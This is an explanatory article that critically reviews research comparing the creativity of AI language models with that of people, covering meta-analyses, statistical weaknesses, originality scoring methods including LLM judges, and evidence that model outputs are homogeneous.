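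The number of test objects matters too, because a result for a fork and a rope may not hold for a shoe. In the Arkansas study, GPT-4 led in semantic distance by 0.05 for the fork and 0.11 for the rope. If each object counts as one case, the average lead is 0.08, but with only two cases the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.30 to 0.46, so these objects alone can't show that the lead extends to others. Adding the two consequences prompts, where GPT-4 led by 0.04 and 0.06, narrows the interval to between 0.02 and 0.11, so the lead probably does extend to other prompts of this kind.

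*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a general correction for test questions that come in related groups. A group counts as one observation if its scores are identical, and each score counts as a separate observation if they are unrelated. Without this correction, researchers can underestimate their uncertainty by a factor of three or more, according to Lin.

The wording of the prompt also affects the rankings. In the plastic-bottle experiment, xAI's Grok 4.1 ranked first of 12 models when the prompt told it that it was the most creative person on the planet, but as low as 11th with other wordings. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first or second with every wording. A team that used only one prompt could have ranked Grok near the top or near the bottom, and more runs with that prompt would only have made the ranking look more certain.

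### A pool of 100 comparisons

A meta-analysis can cover far more models and tasks than a single experiment. For their meta-analysis, Holzner and colleagues searched three databases for papers published up to 2 May 2025 and included 28, two of which they added by hand. The 21 papers that compared models with people supplied 100 comparisons involving 4,582 people. The team converted each comparison into Hedges' g, which is positive when the AI did better.

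They assumed that each comparison has its own true effect, since the tasks and models differ, and estimated the average and spread of those effects. The average was −0.05, with a 95% interval from −0.26 to 0.16 (p = 0.65), so there was no significant difference between models and people.

The spread is more informative than the average. The team reports an I² of 98.9%, which means that chance explains only about 1% of the variation between the comparisons and real differences explain the rest. The standard deviation of the true effects is about 1.04. If they follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie between about −2.1 and 2.0. So although there is no difference on average, people often win by a wide margin, and models do so about as often.

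Holzner and colleagues also looked at parts of the collection separately:

| Comparisons | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses (AUT) | +0.86 | 0.36 to 1.35 |
| Consequences task | +1.22 | 0.02 to 2.42 |
| Creative writing | −0.72 | −1.01 to −0.42 |
| GPT-4 | +0.50 | 0.13 to 0.87 |
| Against laypeople | +0.92 | 0.20 to 1.63 |
| Against business participants | +0.54 | −0.58 to 1.66 |
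| Against academics | −0.22 | −0.45 to −0.001 |

The results by task agree with the individual studies, in which models did well on short tests and worse on stories. The rows for participants are much less reliable.

### Where the comparisons come from

According to the table of included studies, 52 of the 100 comparisons come from one paper, the entrance-exam study by Sun and colleagues, which covered 13 tasks and several models. *A Confederacy of Models*, the contest to write about a pterodactyl, supplies another 12.

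A meta-analysis normally gives more weight to more precise results. Here the true effects vary so much that precision hardly matters, and each comparison gets about 1% of the weight. The exam study has about half of the total weight because it supplies 52 comparisons, all using the same 467 applicants. Holzner and colleagues take the small weight of each comparison as a sign that no single experiment dominates. They also checked their result by leaving out one comparison at a time, but this always keeps at least 51 from the exam study, so it cannot show how much the average depends on that paper.

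The formula for effective sample size gives a rough idea of the damage. For groups of unequal size it becomes

100² / (100 + ρ × the sum of n(n − 1) over all the papers)

where n is the number of comparisons from each paper, and the sum over the 21 papers is 2,858. If results from the same paper correlate at only 0.2, the 100 comparisons are worth about 15 independent ones, and the interval around the average widens to between about −0.6 and 0.5. The figure of 0.2 is a guess, and the exam study's results did vary a good deal between tasks. Even so, the published interval is probably much too narrow.

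The number of comparisons a paper supplied did not depend on how much evidence it contained. *A Confederacy of Models* tested 12 models and counts 12 times, while a study of short stories that tested 60 models counts once. Within *A Confederacy of Models*, early open models such as Alpaca, Dolly and Koala each have as much influence on the average as GPT-4.

The same table shows why the participant results are hard to interpret. The figure for laypeople is based on seven comparisons, six of them from Zhang and colleagues' experiment with the AUT. Those six are also half of the 12 AUT comparisons, so it is unclear whether the models did so well because they were compared with laypeople or because the task was the AUT. Of the 76 comparisons with "academics", 52 involve the exam applicants, and the label also covers the 151 adults whom the Arkansas team recruited online. Only three comparisons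 involve business participants.

The consequences result comes entirely from the Arkansas study. The misprinted F values in that paper don't seem to have affected the result, because the paper's averages and standard deviations imply an effect of about 1.2 (0.05 / 0.041), which matches the pooled figure.

### Studies that may be missing

Publication bias arises when striking results are published more easily than dull ones, and small studies are the most vulnerable to it. Guzik's study compared eight model submissions with 24 students. In a study of that size, a gap has to exceed about 0.83 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true gap were 0.4, every significant result would be at least twice the true size. If journals published only those results, the published average would be badly inflated.

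Researchers look for publication bias by plotting each result against its precision. Without bias, large studies should lie close to the average and small ones should scatter evenly on both sides, forming a funnel. A gap on one side suggests that some small studies were never published. Holzner and colleagues found such a gap with a standard test (p = 0.001). They then applied a correction called trim-and-fill, which adds mirror images of the unmatched results. It added 24 comparisons on the side favouring AI and moved the average from −0.05 to +0.36 (interval 0.13 to 0.60).

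By the corrected estimate, AI is significantly more creative than people. The results section reports this plainly, but the methods section says that the tests revealed "no substantial concerns regarding bias", and the abstract gives only the uncorrected estimate, which conflicts with the corrected one.

The corrected figure is no better than the original, though. To raise the average that far, 24 extra comparisons with roughly equal weight would have to favour AI by about 2.1 standard deviations on average. Two dozen results like that are unlikely to have gone unpublished when such findings were making headlines. Trim-and-fill assumes that missing studies caused the gap, but a gap also appears when small studies differ in kind from large ones. The smaller comparisons may have used weaker models or involved more stories, where people do better. The test also treats the 52 related results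 from one paper as independent, which distorts the plot.

### The second meta-analysis

De Rooij and Biskjaer (2025), in *Has AI Surpassed Humans in Creative Idea Generation?*, pooled 115 effects from 17 studies that appeared between January 2022 and January 2025. They covered only idea generation, so stories and poems did not lower the models' average. Dolan (2025), in *Despite the hype, generative AI hasn’t outshined humans in creative idea generation*, reports that the judges did not know which ideas came from a machine.

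The average slightly favoured AI, but the difference was not significant. AI at first seemed to have an advantage in originality, but it came from a few studies with very large effects. The team also found no significant advantage for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 taken separately, whereas Holzner's team found one for GPT-4. The two teams selected different studies, and a few large effects are enough to determine whether GPT-4's lead is significant.

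De Rooij and Biskjaer found no sign of publication bias, which is another reason to doubt the 24 missing comparisons. But such tests often fail to detect a real bias when there are only 17 studies.

The researchers told Dolan that the idea of AI being more creative than people rests on "a few striking findings" rather than a consistent pattern, which is a fair reading of their data. They also suggested that a model asked for a creative idea may give the one that people have most often called creative, which would limit how original it can be. This may be true, but the pooled result is not specific evidence for it. An average near zero would also appear if models were excellent at some tasks and poor at others, or if the results of strong and weak models cancelled out. The researchers call their analysis early and relatively small.

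### An average over unlike tasks

Pooling makes most sense when the studies measure nearly the same thing, such as the effect of one drug on one illness. Listing uses for a brick and writing a short story have much less in common. Suppose a collection contained only these two kinds of task, with Holzner's effects of +0.86 for unusual uses and −0.72 for writing. If 40% of the comparisons were about unusual uses and 60% about writing, the average would be −0.09. With the proportions reversed, it would be +0.23. The mixture depends on which tests researchers found convenient, and the average doesn't show how well a chatbot will do on a particular task.

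Defenders of pooling can point out that Holzner's team used a method that allows true effects to differ, and that the average only summarizes them. The pooled results also count against the claim that the models tested up to early 2025 were better than people at creative tasks in general, because many comparisons fell on each side of zero. The separate results for each kind of task are more useful than the overall average, and would be more useful still if each paper had the same weight.

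The choice of papers also limits the pooled result. Holzner's team searched for titles containing "creativity", "creative", "ideation" or "idea", so the 28 papers do not include Guzik's *The originality of machines* or Porter and Machery's poetry experiment. The ten-word test with 100,000 people is missing too.

### Newer models

Neither meta-analysis covers GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro, which Haase and colleagues tested in December 2025, or anything released in 2026. Holzner's list of models ends with GPT-4o and Claude and includes no reasoning models, and the studies in the other analysis tested models from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and Claude. The plastic-bottle experiment cannot fill the gap in newer models because it had no human participants.

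Later meta-analyses have mostly tested whether people do better with AI than without it. Holzner and colleagues had found a modest gain of 0.27 across 21 comparisons. *Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement* pooled 141 effects from 44 studies and also found that people did significantly better with AI. *Can Generative AI influence creativity?*, presented in April 2026, covers 12 experiments with students. It reports a moderately strong effect in studies where the students rated their own creativity, but self-ratings are weak evidence about the quality of their work. *Generative AI makes creative output more homogeneous* (2026) instead pools results on how similar the outputs are. None of these shows how a 2026 model working alone compares with people.

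Individual studies suggest that how models compare with people has been changing. One of the 28 papers Holzner pooled, by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett, found that models scored significantly below people on average. In Qiu and Hu's later word-chain test, the 20 top-ranked models matched ordinary adults and scored clearly higher than a group ranked around 75th (p < 0.001). Pooling both groups with equal weight would therefore have given "AI" a lower score than the models most people were using.

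## How originality is scored

Holzner's team pooled human ratings with distances that a program computed from word vectors, as though the two measured the same thing. They often agree on answers written by people, but they use different information, and some methods reward answers that no reader would call good.

The simplest method, used in the Torrance tests, treats rare ideas as original. When researchers measure rarity among their own participants, the score depends on how many people took part. If one person in ten thinks of using a brick as a bookend, someone who suggests it in a group of ten has a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of being the only one and getting full credit for a common idea. In a group of 200, that practically never happens. Scoring by rarity also rewards nonsense, because other participants are unlikely to give the same answer.

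### Distance between the object and the answer

A distance score uses only the name of the object and the text of the answer, so it doesn't measure whether the idea would work. Suppose brick lies at (4, 3) on an invented two-dimensional map, doorstop at (3, 4), chalk at (1, 7) and semicolon at (3, −4). One minus the cosine gives distances from brick of 0.04 for doorstop, 0.29 for chalk and 1 for semicolon. Semicolon scores more than three times as high as chalk, even though grinding a brick into chalk is a clever idea and nobody can use a brick as a semicolon.

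When an answer has several words, the program must first combine their vectors, and the score depends on the method. Suppose sidewalk is at (7, −1), which is also 0.29 from brick. Adding the coordinates of sidewalk and chalk gives (8, 6), which points in the same direction as brick, so "sidewalk chalk" scores 0. Multiplying them instead gives (7, −7), and the same answer scores 0.86.

Beaty and Johnson found both effects in real answers. Longer answers tended to score lower with added vectors (a correlation of −0.25) and higher with multiplied vectors (0.47). Human raters also gave longer answers better marks (0.41), so Beaty and Johnson prefer multiplication. That is reasonable for matching the raters, but some of the agreement arises simply because both scores rise with length. If length were the only link between distances and ratings, they would still correlate at about 0.47 × 0.41 =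 0.19.

The best evidence for distance scores comes from the same study. Four raters marked the uses that 171 people gave for a box and a rope, and the distances from five word maps, calculated with multiplied vectors, correlated with the ratings at 0.91. With added vectors the correlation was −0.37, meaning that uses with higher ratings tended to get lower distance scores. The 0.91 is less impressive than it looks, because it relates what the five maps have in common to what the four raters have in common, after a statistical model has removed the quirks of each. Most studies use a cruder score. With GloVe alone, the distances correlated with each rater's marks at only 0.21 to 0.26 for the box and 0.29 to 0.50 for the rope, though a single rater's marks are noisy too. The correlation also varies by language. *Scoring German Alternate Uses Items Applying Large Language Models* cites correlations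 with human ratings from 0.23 in Hebrew to 0.52 in English.

Beaty and Johnson validated their scores on people's answers, and the result may not carry over to models. People asked to be creative mostly give sensible answers without being told to, so among their answers a greater semantic distance usually means a better idea. A model that gave more odd answers would score higher on distance but lower with human raters.

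Chatbots outscored people on both semantic distance and human ratings in Koivisto and Grassini's study, and again when Carolus and colleagues repeated it. But both teams edited the chatbots' answers first. Koivisto and Grassini removed the expression "DIY", which the chatbots had used 14 times in 33 sessions, while the 256 people had used it only twice. Carolus and colleagues cut the chatbots' full sentences down to a few words by hand.

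The Arkansas study, *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, is harder to interpret because it scored originality by distance alone and GPT-4's answers were much longer than people's. The extra words could have raised or lowered GPT-4's score, depending on how the program combined them.

### Overlap with existing text

Another way to measure originality is to check how much of a text's wording already exists elsewhere. Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024) introduced the Creativity Index to do this in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*. They suspected that much of the apparent creativity of language models comes from the human writing they were trained on.

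The index compares a text with a very large collection of web pages. For a minimum length L, it takes the share of the text's words that do not belong to any run of L or more words found in the collection. It then adds up these shares over a range of lengths. Suppose the first six words of a ten-word sentence appear in that order on a page in the collection, but no run of five or more words that includes any of the last four does. For L = 5 and L = 6, only the last four words are unmatched, so the share is 0.4. From L = 7 upwards, the share is 1. Over lengths 5 to 12, the total is 0.4 + 0.4 + 6 = 6.8 out of a possible 8, or 85%. Over lengths 5 to 7, the same sentence gets 1.8 out of 3, or 60%.

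Professional writers and historical figures scored 66.2% higher on average than models of the time, such as ChatGPT and Llama 2 Chat. Classic authors such as Hemingway and Dickens scored highest. Telling ChatGPT to be "bold and creative" did not significantly change its score.

The choice of range affects the results. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied the index to 150 film plots by people and 150 by models. With one reference collection and L = 5 only, people's plots scored 0.65 and the models' 0.47. With lengths from 5 to 11, the scores were 0.92 and 0.87, so most of the gap disappeared. The paper also applied the index to solutions to practical problems and to research papers. Unconventional solutions scored almost the same as conventional ones, as did accepted papers and rejected ones. This would be expected, because people usually describe new ideas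 in ordinary phrases.

New wording can also be bad. For *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 26 professional writers read passages from *New Yorker* fiction and passages by models, and made 8,618 judgments of individual expressions. An expression counted as creative if it was novel, made sense by itself and fitted its context. The quarter of expressions with the rarest wording failed this test in about 91% of judgments. One that failed was GPT-5's "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". One writer admired "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", although its wording is common.

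Rare wording was somewhat associated with creativity. But 9% of judgments in that quarter called an expression creative, which is not far above the 7% of all judgments that called an expression novel. The writers' judgments matched the index on one point. In a small follow-up, expressions by GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 had about half the odds of being judged creative that human expressions had, though each model contributed only five passages.

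The index therefore separates celebrated authors from models fairly well, but it is little help in telling which of two stories is more creative. When Tutone and colleagues compared it with readers' ratings of their 200 stories, its correlation was 0.07 with creativity and at most 0.11 with each of the other ten qualities they rated. Perplexity, which measures how unexpected each word is to a language model, did no better. Its correlations with the ratings were mostly weak and negative, so readers slightly preferred predictable text.

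### People as judges

Researchers check automatic scores against readers' opinions, so the quality of those opinions matters. In the Consensual Assessment Technique, the starting point for Chakrabarty's team, experts work independently and get little guidance about what counts as creative, because the method relies on their own sense of it. Experts who disagree can meet afterwards to discuss their marks.

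Most studies of unusual uses rely on a looser version. The raters are often undergraduates with brief training. According to Beaty and Johnson, many studies skip the discussion to save time, and raters who score thousands of answers tire and become less reliable.

Carolus and colleagues reported their raters' agreement as Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

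The agreement score is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance. The overall score was 0.41, so the raters disagreed about 59% as much as they would by chance. Agreement was 0.48 on people's ideas and 0.30 on the chatbots'. By a related measure, agreement was 0.64 on the chatbots' uses for a pencil but −0.05, or no agreement, on their uses for a box.

The lower alpha for chatbots may mean that their ideas were more alike in quality, rather than harder to judge. Alpha is roughly the share of the variance in marks that comes from real differences between ideas, and the rest comes from the raters' errors. Suppose the marks on people's ideas have a variance of 1, of which 0.48 is real and 0.52 is error. If the raters made errors of the same size on the chatbots' ideas, an alpha of 0.30 implies a real variance of only about 0.22. This smaller spread fits Koivisto and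 Grassini's finding that chatbots gave fewer bad answers than people.

Errors of this kind distort comparisons of best ideas more than comparisons of averages, where they cancel out over thousands of marks from raters who do not know the source. Suppose all five of someone's ideas deserve a 3 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.7. The best-rated idea will score about 3.8 on average (3 + 1.16 × 0.7), and the best of a longer list would score higher still. Adjusting for the number of ideas, as Carolus and colleagues did, should remove most of the advantage of a longer list.

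Because of the low alpha, Carolus and colleagues asked two new raters to mark illogical answers. These raters agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.39 (like alpha, kappa corrects for chance). After the two discussed their differences, the team set the ratings of 247 answers to zero, 156 from people and 91 from chatbots.

Agreement is not always low, however. In the Amsterdam study by Stevenson's team, the two trained judges' ratings correlated at between 0.67 and 0.84, depending on the quality they were rating, according to *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026).

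### A scorer that learned from people's ratings

A program can also learn to imitate human raters from answers they have already scored. *Scoring German Alternate Uses Items Applying Large Language Models* reports that these programs have recently surpassed distance scores. One of them is Open Creativity Scoring with Artificial Intelligence (OCSAI), and Dinu and colleagues cite earlier research in which its scores correlated highly with human judgment.

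Dinu and colleagues used a version of OCSAI that incorporates GPT-4 to compare 24 people with 24 models. The people were Romanian students of English, aged 19 to 25, who took the test in a supervised classroom. None was a native speaker, which puts them at a disadvantage in a test of playing with English. The tasks included inventing a word for "a person completely relying on chatbots" and finding a new name for angry small dogs. Each participant gave 48 answers.

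On a scale from 0 to 1, the models averaged 0.52 and the students 0.48. The difference was significant for originality and flexibility but not for elaboration (p = 0.26), which OCSAI measures by counting words. OCSAI has no flexibility score, so the team entered every pair of a participant's answers to the same question and averaged the scores. They also used its metaphor setting for all originality scores, even for invented words.

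Nobody rated the answers by hand, so the 0.04 lead depends on whether OCSAI, a scorer built on a language model, scores people's and models' inventions by the same standard. One student's results give some reason to doubt that it does. The team separately computed how much each participant's answers differed in meaning from everyone else's, and this student came first by a wide margin, with words such as "barkative" and "LLMoron", but OCSAI ranked the student 12th of the 24 people. The inventions may have been odd without being good, or OCSAI may have underrated jokes that readers would have liked.

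### Language models as judges

The cheapest way to score a long text is to give a language model the text and a scoring guide and ask for a mark. Tutone and colleagues compared such a judge with human readers. The human-written stories came from a Reddit forum where amateurs write stories from prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 each wrote 20 stories of 200 to 500 words from other prompts on the same forum. The readers were 115 volunteers, ranging from professors to people outside universities, who rated one story at a time on 11 qualities without knowing its source. The judge, Meta's Llama 3.3, was given the same texts, also without their sources, and scored one quality at a time so that its mark for fluency, for example, could not influence its mark for originality.

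| Average score out of 5 | Readers, human stories | Readers, AI stories | LLM judge, human stories | LLM judge, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |

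The readers' scores differed significantly only for elaboration and authenticity, where the AI stories scored higher. The judge, Llama, scored the AI stories significantly higher on all 11 qualities, and gave every AI story the full 5 on six of them, including creativity. Llama had written none of the stories, so it was not favouring its own work, but it seems to have favoured text that reads like a model's.

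On overall creativity, though, the bias is smaller than the full marks suggest. The judge put the AI stories 0.10 points ahead and the readers put them 0.11 ahead. Readers' marks had a standard deviation of about 0.9, so their gap is about 0.12 standard deviations. The judge gave nearly everything a 5, so its marks varied less, and its similar gap is about 0.35 standard deviations and easily significant. The bias is much clearer for novelty, where the judge's gap is 0.70 points and the readers' is 0.15.

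A judge that gives nearly every story a 5 cannot rank stories well either. Tutone and colleagues measured agreement between the judge's and readers' rankings of the human stories using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two judges put every pair of stories in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. It was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Readers gave high creativity marks to stories they found novel, surprising and valuable, while the judge's creativity marks correlated most strongly with elaboration and not at all with surprise.

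Some of this disagreement must come from the readers, since each story had only about 2.2 evaluations on average (441 in total). If single readers were as unreliable as the raters in the study by Carolus and colleagues, even a perfect judge would reach a τ of only about 0.57 against the readers' average scores. That is still well above 0.23.

A second weakness is that many readers probably read the amateur human stories in a translation by Gemini 3 Pro. Readers could choose between English and Italian, and 105 of the 115 were native speakers of Italian. The translation may have made the two groups of stories seem more alike than they were.

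LLM judges do not always favour AI text. In the tests by Lu, Liu and colleagues, the best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave film plots by people 2.69 out of 5 and the models' plots 2.02. The judge, the scoring guide and the texts all differed from Tutone's, so any of them could explain the reversal. Lu, Liu and colleagues also found that judges were consistent across three runs in only 40% of cases. Asking whether a solution was "unconventional" instead of "conventional" produced contradictory verdicts about 20% of the time. On research papers, the correlation between the judges' and human reviewers' scores for contribution was at most 0.23.

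### The case for better judges

Defenders of LLM judges reply that these results come from older models with simple instructions. Several 2026 papers report better agreement with people. In *Breaking Homogeneity*, Qwen3.6-27B rated 139 of the Amsterdam answers, and its ratings correlated at 0.57 to 0.64 with the average rating of the two human judges. The paper argues that this is close enough to the agreement between trained people to justify using the model as a judge. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), GPT-5.1 agreed with human annotators about which of two research proposals was more original in 43 of 60 cases, compared with an average of 30 for guessing.

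Originality may be harder for such judges to assess than other qualities. *Beyond One Path* (2026) tested AI agents on problems that allow several solutions. A judge and human annotators agreed on 90% of comparisons about whether an attempt was well grounded, but on 77% of those about originality.

Models also agree with one another. In *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), five judge models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, scored the same 950 answers. Their agreement on novelty (alpha = 0.65) was higher than that among the people who rated uses for a box or a rope. This shows that the choice of judge matters less than one might fear, but it is not evidence that the judges are right, because judges with the same bias would also agree.

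The most thorough attempt to improve scoring is *Decoupled Analysis-Judging* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). It used a six-step problem-solving task like the one Byrge's team gave GPT-4o. Two human evaluators had marked 200 complete responses, with an agreement of 0.84.

CreaEval splits the scoring between two models. The first goes through the response step by step and writes short notes on each criterion, such as "a minor issue" for a badly chosen problem. It also carries a summary of each step forward, because a solution in the third step has to address the problem chosen in the second. The second model receives the scoring guide and the notes but not the response, so fluent prose cannot sway its scores. Agreement with the human evaluators was measured with a form of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It was 0.64 for CreaEval, compared with 0.24 for a judge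 that scored the response directly. On the originality of unusual uses, it rose from 0.27 to 0.74. Agreement fell to 0.49 without the summaries, and to 0.01 when the first model wrote its notes on all six steps at once.

CreaEval also gave fewer inflated marks than the other methods that needed no training. It was much less effective at reducing the bias toward length, lowering the correlation between the length of the action plan and its mark for development by only about 6%.

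These results weaken the claim that language models cannot judge creativity, but agreement with people does not show that a model judges human and AI work fairly. A model could rank the stories within each group exactly as readers do but add a point to every AI story. Its scores would correlate perfectly with the readers' rankings within each group, yet it could still pick the wrong winner between a human story and an AI story. *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, a review of this research, makes the general point that a correlation does not make automatic scores interchangeable with human ones.

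Kappa is a stricter test because it falls when a judge's marks are consistently too high. A judge with a kappa of 0.64 could still make errors that favour one kind of author. Tutone and colleagues have published their 200 stories with the readers' ratings, so anyone could run CreaEval on them and check whether its marks for the two groups are as close as the readers' were.

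## Product ideas and the sameness of many outputs

Creativity tests that use readers, distance scores or LLM judges nearly always score one answer at a time. A model can therefore do well on all of them while giving thousands of users much the same answer. This does not matter to someone who needs one idea for a birthday present, but a company looking for a new product needs ideas that differ from one another.

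### One idea among a hundred people

Suppose 100 people each ask a chatbot for a product idea, and it suggests the same folding desk lamp to all of them. Judges give the lamp 4 out of 5, so the group's average score is 4. Another 100 people work without a chatbot and think of 100 different products, which score 3.5 on average. The chatbot group has the higher average score but only one idea.

Suppose a typical idea has a 1% chance of becoming a hit. The 100 different products then have a 63% chance of including at least one hit. If the lamp is three times as likely to become a hit as a typical idea, the chatbot group's chance is 3%.

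Real groups fall somewhere between these extremes. One way to describe them is the effective number of ideas:

effective number = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Here p is the share of the group that has a given idea, and the sum covers every idea. The result is 1 if everyone has the same idea and 100 if 100 people all have different ones. If 80 people suggest the lamp and the other 20 each suggest something else, the group has 21 different ideas but an effective number of only 3.0. This measure requires someone to decide when two ideas count as the same, so most researchers instead average the semantic distance over all pairs of ideas in a set. A low average means the ideas are alike.

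### GPT-4's products for students

*Ideas Are Dimes A Dozen* (Girotra, Meincke and colleagues, 2023) compared product ideas from GPT-4 with those of students at an elite university. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026), a longer paper from an enlarged team, describes the method most clearly. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 50 MBA students had proposed products for college students that could sell for $50 or less. The team drew 200 of these ideas at random and generated another 200 with GPT-4, half of them using a prompt that included six successful ideas from earlier courses. College-age Americans then rated how likely they would be to buy each product, with about 20 ratings per idea.

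*Ideas Are Dimes A Dozen* reports an average purchase probability of 40.4% for the students' ideas, compared with 46.8% for GPT-4's ideas without examples and 49.3% with them. Of the 40 best-rated ideas, 35 came from GPT-4. The percentages are useful for ranking ideas but not for forecasting sales, because the answer "probably would not purchase" counts as a 25% chance of buying.

Terwiesch and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's ideas led in purchase intent only because they were described more persuasively. They had a model rewrite the students' ideas in GPT-4's style and showed them to new raters. The rewriting raised purchase intent by only 0.9 percentage points, which was not significant, so GPT-4's lead seems to come from the products themselves. Raters found the students' ideas slightly more novel, though (40.6% against about 36% on a scale from "not at all" to "extremely").

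*Ideas Are Dimes A Dozen* (2023) did not measure how similar GPT-4's ideas were to one another. It leaves that question open, but notes that 200 diverse ideas are better than 200 similar ones.

### The toy made from a brick and a fan

In 2024 Byung Cheol Lee and Jaeyeon Chung published experiments in which people solved everyday problems, such as choosing a gift or reusing unwanted items. Some used ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), some used Google and some had no help. Ordinary people and experts with more than five years of business experience rated the results without knowing how the participants had produced them. Both groups of raters found the ideas from ChatGPT more creative, according to Rice University's *ChatGPT could help people with creativity in everyday tasks, study says*. Lee and Chung described those ideas as "incrementally new rather than radically new".

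The result held up when Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reran the analysis from the raw data in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT"*, with effect sizes from 0.32 to 1.88. They also found that people who spent longer on ChatGPT's suggestions did not have more creative ideas. If people add so little, the variety of a group's ideas depends mostly on the model.

In 2025, Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch reanalysed Lee and Chung's data to test how varied the ideas were. One task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Nine people who used ChatGPT independently called their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle", and 94% of the ChatGPT group's ideas overlapped with someone else's, according to Mack Institute's *New in Nature*. Every idea from people working without ChatGPT was unique. Across five experiments, the ChatGPT groups had significantly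 less varied ideas in 37 of 45 comparisons.

The toy is the institute's showcase example, so the contrast was probably smaller elsewhere. The 45 comparisons also come from only five experiments, and many must reuse the same ideas. One experiment showed no clear drop. Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?* reports that the researchers attribute this to a task so narrow that answers could not vary much. It adds that participants often typed similar prompts, so users caused some of the sameness.

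Lee and Chung's conclusion still holds after this reanalysis, because their tasks were about individual creativity. Someone who gets a good gift idea from ChatGPT is no worse off if a stranger gets the same one. Similar ideas become a problem when a company pools them.

### Five sets of ideas

Terwiesch and colleagues then measured the variety of the student products and of ideas from three earlier studies. One of these studies collected business ideas for a circular economy, which reuses materials, and supplied two datasets, one of unmet needs and one of solutions to them. The others were the Arkansas and Amsterdam studies. In the table, a higher average distance means more varied ideas. The ranges cover several ways of prompting the model.

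| Ideas | People's average distance | Models' average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Products for students (GPT-4) | 0.78 | 0.57–0.59 |
| Unmet needs in a circular economy (GPT-4) | 0.75 | 0.36–0.55 |
| Solutions to those needs (GPT-4) | 0.62 | 0.32–0.44 |
| Consequences of an impossible event (GPT-4) | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Unusual uses for objects (GPT-3) | 0.83 | 0.81 |

People's ideas were more varied in all five datasets. The effect sizes range from 0.38 for unusual uses to 5.54 for some of the business ideas, but the largest ones exaggerate the practical difference. Each idea's score is its average distance from all the other ideas in its set, and averaging over so many pairs leaves little variation between scores. In the student-product data, the standard deviation of the scores is only about 0.05, so a gap of 0.19 becomes an effect size of about 4. The distances are a better measure of how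 alike the ideas are.

Similar wording could make different products look alike. To test this, the team had a model rewrite all 400 product ideas, and 80–90% of the gap remained. The Arkansas data need the same check, because GPT-4 answered in long sentences and people answered in a few words.

GPT-4's narrower range of ideas also made some commercial sense. Students' ideas that were far from anything GPT-4 suggested tended to score lower on purchase intent. Students and GPT-4 had the same number of ideas above the overall median for both novelty and purchase intent, and the students' extra variety lay largely in unusual products that few raters wanted. However, a survey of first impressions is a poor way to spot the rare odd idea that later succeeds.

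These figures, like the Hong Kong ones, compare many people with one model, so they do not show that GPT-4 has a narrower range than a single student.

### Models from different companies

If one model repeats itself, users could in principle restore variety by choosing different models. Wenger and Kenett tested this in *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026), with detailed figures in their 2025 preprint, *We're Different, We're the Same*. They gave 102 online volunteers and 22 models three tests: unusual uses for five objects, word chains, and the ten-word test. The main comparison used seven of the models, each from a different company, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.

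When answers were scored individually, the models did slightly better than people on unusual uses and the ten-word test and slightly worse on word chains. Models and people differed much more in how far one participant's answers were from another's.

| Test | Distance between people | Distance between models |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Unusual uses, one-word answers only | 0.85 | 0.71 |
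| Word chains | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.82 | 0.67 |

In the one-word row, which includes only one-word answers, the gap on unusual uses falls from 0.28 to 0.14, so the format of the answers may account for up to half of it. The rest looks like real overlap, which also appears on the ten-word test, where everyone gives the same number of single words. If any volunteers used a chatbot, the measured gap is smaller than the true one.

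The outputs of five versions of Meta's Llama differed from one another about as much (0.441) as those of models from unrelated companies (0.445). Switching companies therefore seems to add no more variety than switching between one company's models. Wenger suspects the training text is the cause, and told Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models*, that most models learn from roughly the same material scraped from the internet.

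### Metaphors for time

Creativity tests are unlike most requests that people type into chatbots, so Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) built Infinity-Chat, a collection of open-ended requests from real users, for *Artificial Hivemind*. They ran some of these requests many times on dozens of models. Their best-known example asks for a metaphor about time. They reported that the answers from 25 models, each responding 50 times, formed just two main clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

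In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined this with answers from 43 of the original models. The river appeared in 90.2% of the answers and weaving in only 3.3%, followed by a long tail of rarer metaphors. This corrects the original description, but answers dominated by one metaphor are hardly more varied than answers dominated by two. In the team's own run with 15 newer models, the answers that offered a single metaphor had an effective number of 1.86 metaphors. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so the example favours the claim that models are all alike.

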